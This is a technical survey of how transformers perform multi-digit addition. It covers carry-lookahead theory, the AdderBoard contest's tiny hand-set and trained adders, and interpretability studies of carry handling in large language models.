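To find the carry out of the top place, one has to combine n states, which takes n − 1 applications of TriAdd. Done one after another, these are n − 1 steps. But associativity allows neighbouring pairs of states to combine at the same time, which halves the number of values at each step. For five digits:

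```
step 1:   a = ST_4∘ST_3      b = ST_2∘ST_1
step 2:   c = a∘b
step 3:   SV_4 = c∘ST_0
```

In general this takes log₂ n steps, rounded up:

| Digits in each number | One after another | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 |
| 64 | 63 | 6 |

An adder needs the carry out of every place. Ladner and Fischer prove that a circuit can compute all of these carries in as many parallel steps as the last one alone requires, using fewer than 4n combining operations for n places. The gain over serial addition grows with the length of the numbers. Brent and Kung, counting individual logic operations, find that at 8 bits their parallel adder takes 12 time units and a serial one takes 15. At 64 bits, the parallel adder takes 24 and the serial one takes 127.

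With gates that take two inputs, no design can do fundamentally better. The last carry depends on nearly every digit, and a circuit d gates deep can draw on at most 2^d inputs. From this, Held and Spirkl (2015), in *Binary Adder Circuits of Asymptotically Minimum Depth, Linear Size, and Fan-Out Two*, derive a minimum depth of log₂ n + 1. Their own adder uses larger building blocks that each combine 2^r places, and this divides the number of levels of blocks by r. With no limit on the size of a block, one level is enough, because each carry has a direct description:

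```
c_n = 1  if some pair at a place j ≤ n totals 10 or more
         and every pair from place j+1 to place n totals 9
```

### What this implies for one or two layers

The logarithmic limit for two-input gates doesn't apply directly to a transformer, because an attention head can draw on many positions at once. However, the head takes a weighted average of those positions, which can't express every function.

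The number of layers still limits chains of steps, because each move of information between positions takes a layer. A two-layer model therefore can't pass a provisional carry along the question from pair to pair, as in the left-to-right table above, because five digits would need four such moves. It has to combine several states within one layer before it writes the leading digit. It could use several heads for this, or one head that either spreads its attention or directs it according to the digits.

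*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) suggests one way for a single head to do this. It proves that one attention head followed by a small MLP can simulate a memory cell that holds one bit and accepts three commands: write 1, write 0, and do nothing. The head gives its highest score to the most recent command that isn't "do nothing". The three commands combine exactly as 1, 0 and U do under TriAdd. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) calls this structure the flip-flop monoid and notes that it is the smallest monoid in which order matters and a write can't be undone.

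For addition, that corresponds to the highest pair below place n that doesn't total nine. In a two-layer decoder-only model for numbers of a fixed length, a first-layer head at D'_n could therefore fetch D_n, and the MLP there could compute the digit sum and ST_n. In the second layer, at the position that predicts A_n, one head would fetch the digit sum for place n and another would attend to the highest pair below place n whose state isn't U. The last MLP would add the carry. If all the lower pairs total nine, the second head would instead attend to a token with a fixed value of 0, such as the plus sign, which serves as the textbook's "kill" below the units.

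This arrangement also avoids the loss of precision that can affect a fixed weighted sum. Suppose that the nines get almost no attention, and that each remaining pair gets at least four times the weight of the next remaining pair below it. The highest remaining pair then gets at least about three quarters of the total weight, however long the numbers are. The head's output is therefore well above one half when that pair carries and well below one half otherwise. The range of attention scores has to grow by only about 1.4 per additional digit.

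A one-layer model can't use this method, because the key at D_n contains nothing about D'_n, so a head can't recognise a nine and skip it. With exact arithmetic, one layer could still add numbers of any fixed length correctly by a different method. A head would give each lower place ten times the weight of the one below it, and the MLP would check whether the total is large enough to carry. In practice, the MLP would have to distinguish 99,999 from 100,000 to get the leading digit of a five-digit sum right, and the relative gap shrinks tenfold with every extra digit.

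So two layers are enough in principle, and depth alone doesn't explain why the one-layer model fails on long cascades. Neither construction shows what a model will learn in training. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the MLPs in their models store TriAdd as a lookup table with nine entries, which is plausible for such a small table but doesn't follow from the mathematics.

High accuracy can't confirm that the network uses this rule either, because other rules are also exact. Quirke and colleagues first considered a method that stores the full total of each pair, from 0 to 18, and adds any carry to it. This method would give the same answer to every sum, so only a test inside the network, such as patching between pairs like 5+5 and 8+9, could distinguish the two.

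## Adders with fewer than a hundred parameters

AdderBoard, a 2026 contest, asks for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. Its organiser, Papailiopoulos, had given Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents, the same prompt to train the smallest adder they could. Claude Code returned a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Contestants have since trained models with about 60 parameters, and have built models with ten or fewer by setting the weights by hand. Several of these models add perfectly without some of the parts that researchers found in larger networks.

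### The rules and the records

An entry qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The test also has ten edge cases, including the longest possible carry chains. The model must be autoregressive and use self-attention. The code around it must be generic, so it can't pair up digits or store a carry. Contestants choose the input format and may reverse the digits.

The 99% threshold is lenient. A rule that passes a carry through two nines but not three would fail on only about 0.3% of random ten-digit sums. A score of 100% is more informative, because that rule should get about 31 of the 10,000 sums wrong. A rule that passes a carry through three nines but not four should get fewer than three wrong, so the edge cases matter too.

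The contest ranks trained models separately from "hand-set" models, whose weights a person or program worked out directly. In April 2026 the leaderboard showed records of 62 parameters for trained models and 10 for hand-set ones. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained model with 57 parameters, which that version of the leaderboard doesn't list. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-set design with 5 parameters that an AI research agent found. All four models answered every test sum correctly.

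These figures depend heavily on what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts a number once even if the model uses it in several places, and it doesn't count fixed sinusoidal position encodings. *TinyAdder*, the code for one family of hand-set models, states its own conventions:

| What *TinyAdder* counts | Parameters |
|---|---|
| every non-zero weight | 95 |
| distinct values, with direct copying free | 36 |
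| distinct values after aggressive sharing, with ready-made number sequences free | 9 |

A parallel contest is stricter and counts frozen tensors as well as trainable ones, according to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*. Zarechnev's model has ten frozen numbers in its position vectors, so its total would be at least 67 if the code stores them as tensors.

In its next session, Ganesan's agent turned four of its five weights into constants in the program and, using a lenient count, reported a one-parameter adder. It also warned that a reviewer might regard the constants as hidden weights. Ganesan's stricter counter gave a total of five. The difference between 10 million and 57 parameters is real, but a difference between 5 and 10 may therefore reflect the counting method more than anything about addition.

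### Inside the trained 57-parameter model

Zarechnev's model has one layer, one attention head and vectors with five entries, two for the digit and three for the position. It reads both numbers from the units digit up and writes the answer in the same order, starting with A_0.

| Part | Parameters | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| digit vectors | 3 | radius, starting angle and spacing of an arc |
| two special positions | 6 | the equals sign and the eleventh answer digit |
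| queries and keys | 13 | where the head attends |
| attention output | 10 | how the head's result enters the residual stream |
| MLP input | 10 | what two hidden units respond to |
| one shared matrix | 10 | the head's values, the MLP's output and the final scores |
| normalisation | 5 | the scale of each entry |

The ten digits lie on an arc of a circle, 7.7° apart. This arrangement makes averaging a good way to add. If the head gives equal weight to digits x and y, the average of their vectors has

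```
direction = start + 7.7° × (x + y) / 2
length    = radius × cos(7.7° × (x − y) / 2)
```

The direction of the vector for a pair of digits depends only on their sum. The pairs 2+1 and 3+0 give vectors that point in the same direction and differ in length by about 2%, so the arc nearly removes the problem that led Kruthoff to call addition by averaging "naive".

The head's queries and keys use only the three position entries, so its attention weights are the same for every sum. D_n, D'_n and A_n share a position vector, much like the shared position numbers of Cho and colleagues. The model predicts A_n at the position of A_(n−1), so the head must attend to digits one place higher. One learned angle makes this possible by shifting the queries relative to the keys.

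Zarechnev also restricts the attention output to multiples of a single fixed vector, so each position receives only one number from the head. The MLP's only other inputs at that position are the position vector and the digit A_(n−1), which the skip connection carries forward.

### Why the carry becomes local

That last digit is very useful. Suppose that the pair below the current place is x and y, and that the model has just written z there. If c_in is the carry that came into that place and c_out the carry that leaves it, then

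```
x + y + c_in = 10 × c_out + z
x + y − z    = 10 × c_out − c_in
```

Both carries are 0 or 1, so there are four possible values:

| Carry out of the lower place | No carry had come in | A carry had come in |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1 |
| one | 10 | 9 |

The model can detect a carry by comparing the difference with any threshold between 0 and 9. It doesn't need to check the lower digits, because z already reflects any carry from them. A pair that totals nine is no longer ambiguous, since the model wrote 9 if no carry came in, which makes the difference 0, and wrote 0 if one did, which makes it 9.

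For 555+448, with the units first, the calculation runs as follows:

| Digit to write | Total of its pair | x + y − z one place below | Carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_0 | 13 | nothing below | 0 | 3 |
| A_1 | 9 | 13 − 3 = 10 | 1 | 0 |
| A_2 | 9 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 0 |
| A_3 | 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 1 |

This is the school method, and the digits already written record each carry. The network runs once for each digit, so a one-layer model gets as many sequential steps as the answer has digits. It needs neither the three-way carry state nor the carry-lookahead logic that combines such states. The one-layer model of Quirke and Barez can't use this method, because it writes the highest digit first.

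The model can account for the carry without representing it as a yes-or-no value. One tenth of x + y − z is either exactly the carry or 0.1 less, so adding it to the total of the current pair gives a result at most 0.1 below the true total. A single weighted sum can do this, with the current pair counting ten times as much as the lower one. On an attention map, each current digit would get about 45% and each lower digit under 5%, which a reader could easily mistake for an even split between the two current digits.

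### Two hidden units

The last step is to subtract ten when the total is too large. The trained arc covers only 69°, so a total of 13 lands past the digit 9 and has to be brought back to 3. In the weighted-sum scheme, the total is at most 9 when no subtraction is needed and at least 9.9 when it is.

A single ReLU unit is poorly suited to applying the same correction to every total of ten or more, because its output is a ramp that keeps rising. A ramp that starts at 9 would correct a total of 19 ten times as strongly as a total of 10. Adding a second ramp with the opposite slope, starting slightly later, makes the output level off. Zarechnev's two units use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and with only one of them the model got 60% of tokens right. An interactive page about the previous version of the model, *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, describes the two units as a push-pull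 pair that detects whether a sum reaches ten. Hand-set entries with 20 and 33 parameters on Papailiopoulos's leaderboard also use two ReLU ramps.

Zarechnev's conclusion that carry detection "genuinely requires two hidden dimensions" holds for this architecture as trained but is too general. A sigmoid is already a step, so one sigmoid unit can replace two ramps.

### Lookahead or feedback?

Zarechnev's write-up gives two accounts of how the model computes carries. In the introduction, Zarechnev argues that the model can't chain carries through outputs it hasn't yet produced, so it uses a carry-lookahead circuit that works from the input digits. Zarechnev later writes that training found "autoregressive carry propagation", meaning that the model gets carries from the digits it has already written.

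The argument in the introduction applies to models that write the highest digit first. Here, A_(n−1) is already in the input when the model predicts A_n. The interactive page uses "lookahead" in a different sense, for the shift of one place that lets the head find the current pair.

The test results suggest that the model uses feedback. Because the attention weights are fixed and the head outputs one number per position, a pure lookahead model would have to compress all the lower places into that number. For 9999999999+1, the kind of sum Zarechnev names as the hardest test case, it would have to detect a difference of one part in ten billion, but ordinary single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven decimal digits. The model got all ten edge cases right, so unless it ran at much higher precision, it must use the previous answer digit, at least in long carry cascades. The same reasoning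 applies to the 67-parameter version.

Overwriting an answer digit would be a more direct test. In 555+443, the model should write 8 and then 9. If an experimenter replaces that 9 with a 0, the difference at the tens becomes 9 instead of 0. A model that relies on feedback should then add a carry that doesn't exist and write 0 for the hundreds, while a lookahead model would still write 9.

### Five weights set by hand

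Ganesan's design uses feedback openly. An agent running the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked it out from the contest rules in eight minutes, for $1.05. The design answered all 10,010 test sums correctly on each of three random seeds.

Each number is followed by a 0 as a separator, so D_n, D'_n and A_n are always 11 tokens apart. A position encoding that repeats every 11 tokens gives all three the same code. One head averages the current pair of digits. The other attends to the previous pair, x and y, and the previous answer digit, z, and outputs (x + y − z)/3. This value is at least 3 when there is a carry and at most 0 when there isn't, so a sigmoid gate with its threshold at 1.5 converts it into the carry. For the units digit, the second head attends only to the two separators, whose zeros give no carry.

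The digits go all the way round the circle, 36° apart, instead of occupying a short arc. The score for each candidate digit k is

```
score(k) = cos( 36° × (pair total + carry − k) )
```

Totals of 13 and 3 point in the same direction, so the reduction modulo 10 needs no extra parameters. The five parameters are the 36° step, the sharpness of the attention, the sharpness and threshold of the gate, and a factor of 2 that turns the average of the current pair back into a sum. By the arithmetic above, the gate is optional, because one tenth of x + y − z could replace the carry. An error of 0.1 is too small to change which digit scores highest.

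### One running total instead of separate columns

Feedback of this kind requires the model to write the units digit first. A model with 36 hand-set parameters, credited to alexlitz on the leaderboard, writes the highest digit first and still gets every test sum right. Its design notes, *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, describe how it forms the whole sum as one number and then reads off the digits, rather than adding column by column.

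The powers of ten come from ALiBi, a standard way to encode position that lowers an attention score in proportion to distance. With a slope of log 10, each extra token of distance divides the attention weight by ten, which is exactly how place value works. Both numbers have the same padded length, so with a reset at the plus sign, D_n and D'_n receive the same weight. Digits the model has already written count as negative. At every step, the running total is therefore what is left to write:

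```
R   = total − (value of the digits already written)
A_n = the digit d for which R / 10^n is closest to d + 0.5
```

For 555+448, R starts at 1003. Dividing by 1000 gives 1.003, which is closer to 1.5 than to 0.5, so the model writes 1 and R falls to 3. The next two digits are 0 and the last is 3. At the last place R is a whole number, equally close to 2.5 and 3.5, so the design has to round up.

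Attention computes averages, but addition requires a sum, so a second head produces 1/N, where N is the number of tokens so far, and the model multiplies the candidate digits by 1/N. The MLP in the second layer then measures how far each candidate is from the running total, and the model outputs the closest one.

In this model, the carry in 5+8 happens when 13 enters the running total, just as it does when a calculator adds two stored numbers. No part of the model holds a digit sum or computes whether a pair reaches ten. A search for nodes that compute make-carry or sum-is-nine would find none, although the model handles every cascade in the test.

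The total can have eleven digits, so the model needs double precision. Its designer doubts that training could find this solution, because the very large scores would probably make training unstable and almost nobody trains in double precision.

### From possible circuits to trained ones

All three designs treat the two digits in each place alike, by giving them the same position code or the same power of ten, and all three feed the digits they write back in as input. They have little else in common. A separate digit sum, a make-carry value and a second layer are each optional, and whether a model needs to handle nines specially depends on the order in which it writes the digits.

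Only one of the three adders learned its weights, and its designer, Zarechnev, had settled much of the solution in advance. Zarechnev cut an existing 242-parameter model down in twelve steps, using patterns in the trained weights to decide what to remove or share. Zarechnev built separate entries for digit and position, shared place codes and position-only attention into the architecture. The angle that shifts the queries is learned, but the idea came from a model with hand-set weights. Up to 80% of the early training examples had many carries. With this mixture, all three runs of a 74-parameter version succeeded, compared with about one in ten runs of a 75-parameter version trained with the earlier recipe. Zarechnev lists one random seed known to work for the 57-parameter version.

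Small changes to the architecture also changed the weights that training produced. The 67-parameter model amplifies one of its digit entries about 16 times as much as the other. When Zarechnev made the MLP reuse the output matrix, which removed ten parameters, the new model instead amplified one of its position entries. If two models this similar end up with different weights, a hand-set design is a poor guide to a network 100,000 times larger.

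Zarechnev estimates how many more parameters a model needs if it has to learn the solution by comparing a trained model's 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 of three hand-set models, a ratio of about 1.4. Compared with the five-parameter design, the ratio is 11, and all of these counts depend on the rules for counting parameters. Failure to train is also weak evidence of a limit on how small a trained model can be. Several contestants saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, but others later trained models with less than a tenth of that.

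A hand-built adder sometimes resembles a trained one. Cho and colleagues set the weights of a one-layer, two-head adder by hand and found its attention patterns strikingly similar to those of a trained model. The similarity is limited to where the heads attend. Their models also write the units digit first.

Quirke and colleagues' larger models write the highest digit first, so they can't use x + y − z to find the leading digit. On long sums, the running-total method would need more precision than these models probably have.

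## Whether large language models add in the same way

General language models learn addition as a by-product of predicting text. Researchers have examined about a dozen of them to see how they add. Like small adders, some have attention heads that pair digits and internal states that separate sums with a carry from sums without one. But for short sums, the more detailed studies describe other methods that hardly involve carries.

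### Staircases in three 7B models

Kruthoff made the most direct comparison. He gave 1,000 sums of two four-digit numbers to three open models of about 7 billion parameters each, Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr, all of which split numbers into single digits. He searched their attention maps for staircases, kept the eight heads that showed one most often, and ablated these in pairs to find a pair that affected the answers.

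| Model | Accuracy | Heads with at least a partial staircase | Accuracy without the chosen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 33% | 164 | 17% |
| Llemma | 87% | 190 | 30% |
| Zephyr | 85% | 239 | 34% or 35% (two pairs) |

The ablated models still responded in the usual way, so the ablation didn't simply break them. In Alpaca, one head of the pair carries information from the first number to the second, and the other carries it from the second number to the answer, much like the two-step route in small decoder-only models. In Llemma, each head performs both steps.

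Llemma's internal states also resemble those of Kruthoff's small models. From about layer 15 onwards, they separate digit pairs that sum to ten or more from pairs that don't, and later they separate answer digits that need a carry from those that don't. The change is clearest at the third answer position in layer 25, where an MLP regroups the states, whereas attention does this in the small models.

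Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right. Each of these models has 1,024 heads, so roughly a sixth to a quarter of them show some kind of staircase, and most of those can't be essential. Kruthoff picked the pairs because removing them lowered accuracy, and the same test on random pairs would show how unusual that drop is. Unlike the small-model ablations, the accuracy figures don't distinguish a lost digit sum from a lost carry. The grouping by carry is not very surprising, since any model that gets 87% of four-digit sums right must distinguish most carries somewhere.

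The models' mistakes show that they lack a reliable way to resolve carries. Carrying errors made up 64% of Llemma's mistakes and 74% of Zephyr's.

### Rotation instead of carrying

Many language models read a number such as 347 as a single token. An attention head can't pair the digits of two such numbers, because each number has only one position. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three such models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

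Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the vector for a number a is close to a linear function of nine quantities:

```
a,  and  cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)  for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
```

The first quantity grows steadily while the others trace circles, so they call the shape a helix. They used activation patching to check that the model relies on it. At the best layer, patching in the full vector raised the score of the matching answer by 8.34. Patching in the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and patching in a PCA approximation with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13.

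They propose that the models add by rotation, as Nanda and colleagues had found for addition modulo 113. For 36+47, the turns for 6 and 7 on the circle with period 10 end at 3, as in Ganesan's five-parameter adder. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the turns for 36 and 47 add up to 298.8°, which corresponds to 83. The model doesn't need to compute whether 6+7 reaches ten, because the angle on the second circle represents the whole number rather than only its tens digit.

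In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for a and b to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a+b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Patching 20 of the 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. The evidence is strongest for how the model stores numbers. A good fit to the helix for a+b shows that the model holds the sum in this form, but a different calculation could have produced the same helix.

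*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which Quirke and colleagues cite, describes a related method in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model combines lookup tables with an estimate of the sum's size, which together are enough for an exact answer. For 36+47, looking up the final digits 6 and 7 gives a final digit of 3. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the nearest number ending in 3 is 83, so the carry is again implicit.

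These two accounts are compatible. The circle with period 10 supplies the final digit, and the linear part and the circle with period 100 supply the size. But the accounts describe different models, so their compatibility shows only that both could be versions of one method.

### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models store each decimal digit separately. They trained probes to read each digit of a number as a point on its own circle. On numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B, which has single tokens for numbers up to 999, and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B, which reads one digit per token. Probes for base-5 digits succeeded 67% and 72% of the time, and those for most other bases less than 20%. Probes that read the whole number as a point on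 a single circle almost never recovered it exactly.

For two-digit numbers, this result doesn't rule out the helix. On the circle with period 100, a number's angle is 36° times its tens digit plus 3.6° times its units digit. The units digit therefore shifts the angle by 0° to 32.4°. A probe that subtracts the midpoint of that range, 16.2°, is never more than 16.2° from the right tens digit, and because neighbouring digits are 36° apart, it can round correctly. It would detect a "tens circle" even if the model stored only the period-100 circle. The failure to recover whole numbers from a single circle is also consistent with a circle that encodes a number's rough size.

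Errors are more informative. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its mistakes were exact multiples of 10 or 100. A model that got the final digit right but estimated the size poorly would be off by 10. Levy and Geva also give 633 as a likely wrong answer to a sum that equals 833, which is harder to explain by a slightly wrong estimate and looks more like an error in one digit alone.

Levy and Geva tested whether the digit circles affect Llama 3 8B's answers by asking it for x + 0 and flipping one digit's circle, which should change that digit by 5 and leave the others alone. The answer changed in exactly this way in only 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably has other information about the number too, as they acknowledge.

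### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a less tidy conclusion. They tested Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations, using only numbers that fit in one token and questions the model answered correctly. In Llama3-8B, a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. Mean-ablating everything outside this circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

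About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Many of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of matching answers. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. For 226−68, it raises the scores of 158 and about 30 other answers, and neurons that respond to other patterns narrow the choice. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as following such rules, which they call heuristics. They counted a neuron if the questions that activated it most overlapped enough with those expected for the rule. Removing a few of the rules relevant to a question sharply lowered accuracy throughout training. They conclude that a separate algorithm is unlikely.

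The heuristics account conflicts with the rotation account less than the papers' titles suggest. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a neuron that reads the helix of a sum would look like a heuristic. It would respond to all answers with the same final digit if it read the circle with period 10, or to a range of answers if it read the linear part. Removing such neurons would make the model less accurate whether or not a rotation came first.

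The disagreement is about whether the model computes one helix for the sum before those neurons act, or whether the neurons work out their patterns independently from the two input numbers. If there is one helix, changing it should shift all the neurons together towards a new answer, whereas independent neurons would have no common source to change.

Neither account includes a separate make-carry value, although a carry from the units into the tens still affects the answer. The small-model circuits and these methods therefore handle the carry differently.

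### Parts shared between addition and subtraction

Quirke and colleagues found that small models trained on both addition and subtraction reuse many nodes for the two operations. They cite Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, for a similar finding in large models, where the same attention heads handle both operations.

That similarity is only weak evidence of a shared algorithm. Both operations need the same two numbers in the same place, so almost any method would benefit from sharing the heads that fetch them. The operations may share less of the calculation that follows. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. This is consistent with the small-model result, because a node there can be a whole MLP layer, and one layer can serve both operations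 even if many of its neurons serve only one.

### How far ahead large models look

Carries matter more when a model writes a long answer one digit at a time from the left. Baeumel and colleagues tested how far such models look ahead, using 5,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. In their one-digit lookahead, the model guesses whether there is a carry when the digits in the next lower place total nine.

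The predicted accuracy of 97.4% on the leading digit assumes that the 19 possible totals of a digit pair are equally likely, but nine is the most common. With random digits and sums below 1000, tossing a coin to guess the carry when a pair totals nine gives about 95% accuracy. Always guessing "no carry" in that case gives about 96%, the most that a one-digit lookahead can achieve.

| Model | Leading digit correct | With one worked example in the prompt |
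|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The two weaker models fit the proposal, but Gemma-2-9B doesn't. Even if all the errors it made when given no example fell on sums where the tens total nine, it would still have got almost nine in ten of those sums right, so it must use the units. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that it tends to add a carry when the carry is uncertain, but a model that always did so would get only about 94% of all sums right.

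Baeumel and colleagues' probes read the units digit of the answer correctly less than 24% of the time while Mistral and Gemma were producing the hundreds. These low scores can't show that the models ignore the units, as one-digit lookahead would predict, because the units affect the hundreds digit only through their carry. A probe that had only the carry information would guess the units digit correctly 19% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues also found a circuit that supplies carries from the next place to the right and confirmed its role by intervention. This is good evidence that one-digit lookahead is a component of how the models add, but it doesn't rule out another route for cascading carries.

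Llama-3 8B has tokens of up to three digits, so it produces a three-digit answer in one step. In the first version of their study, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums, which it answers in two tokens. The larger tokens moved the carry problem to the boundary between these two tokens. The model did well when the hundreds digits alone produced the carry into the first token. It did much worse on sums such as 111,382+111,634, where the hundreds digits add to nine and produce a carry only because they receive one from the tens.

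When a model wrongly starts its answer to 246+155 (401) with a 3, it tends to continue to 391. A model that infers carries from the digits it has already written would do the same, because a leading 3 implies that the tens received no carry. But when a model wrongly starts its answer to 256+142 (398) with a 4, it typically writes 400, whereas inferring carries from the written digits would give 408. Baeumel and colleagues think the model is staying close to the true total, which fits an estimate of size better than digit-by-digit addition.

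### A carry with noise

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model reads one digit per token, and they examined its last layer just before each answer digit. At the fifth digit, probes could read the sum of the column's digits modulo 10 with 98.6% accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.8%. These two quantities are the closest parallel to the digit sum and resolved carry in the small models.

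The carry, however, seems to be a matter of degree. Wen and colleagues define a carry potential:

```
potential = (total one place below) / 10
          + (total two places below) / 100 + ...
carry     = potential, rounded down
```

The potential is the running total from the hand-set 36-parameter adder, restricted to the lower places. If the model estimates it with some noise, most of its mistakes should occur when the true value is near a whole number. They did, and the best fit gave a noise level of about 0.05. The noise rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five.

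A noise level of 0.05 implies that the model looks ahead more than one place, but not many more. The next place changes the potential in steps of 0.1, which the model can mostly distinguish. The place after that changes it in steps of 0.01, so the model can distinguish only large differences there, and it can't distinguish digits further right.

Suppose the same noise applied to sums of two numbers, and the next pair of digits totals nine. If the pair below it totals 18, the potential is 1.08 and the model would miss the carry about 5% of the time. If that pair totals 10, the potential is 1.00 and the model would miss the carry half the time. The two cases would be equally hard under a strict one-digit lookahead, while the exact three-way rule would get both right.

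Two interventions support the idea that carries are the weak point. Pushing the model's state along the direction between two carry values changed the digit it wrote, and states near a boundary needed a smaller push. Wen and colleagues also used the probes to correct inconsistent answers. Accuracy per digit reached 96.0% when they replaced the probe's carry with the true one, compared with 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum instead. They didn't trace the heads and MLPs that compute either value, so the network resembles the small models in what it represents, but its circuits could be quite different.

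### What could produce the differences

Differences in tokenization are the most obvious cause of the apparent disagreement. The rotation and heuristics studies used numbers that fit in a single token, so the model never had to pass a carry between positions. The studies by Kruthoff and by Wen and colleagues used models with one token per digit and found signs of separate digit sums and carries. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the studies answered different questions. But using one token per digit doesn't guarantee accurate carrying, as the errors of Mistral and Qwen show.

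Training data probably matters as well. Quirke and colleagues trained their small models only on arithmetic questions, with extra examples of carry cascades. Most ordinary text isn't arithmetic, so a general model has little to gain from learning long cascades. Satariyan and colleagues contrast their multiplication models with pretrained models, which rely on heuristics. They attribute the difference to the pretrained models' data, which didn't force them to learn a systematic carry, and to a format with no separate position for the carry.

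Large models also have many more layers, 28 in GPT-J and 36 in Qwen3-4B, compared with two or three in the small adders. They can spread a step over several layers or use several methods in parallel. Kruthoff's three-layer models had no single decision head, so a search for one in a 7B model could fail even if the model followed the same steps as the small adders.

These comparisons change the tokens, the data and the depth together, so they can't show how much each contributes. Quirke and colleagues "make no transfer claim" for their circuits, though they think larger models could in principle learn the same mechanisms with suitable training. One could test this by training a model like Llemma further on sums with many carry cascades, then patching the carry at one place to see whether only the digits that depend on it change.
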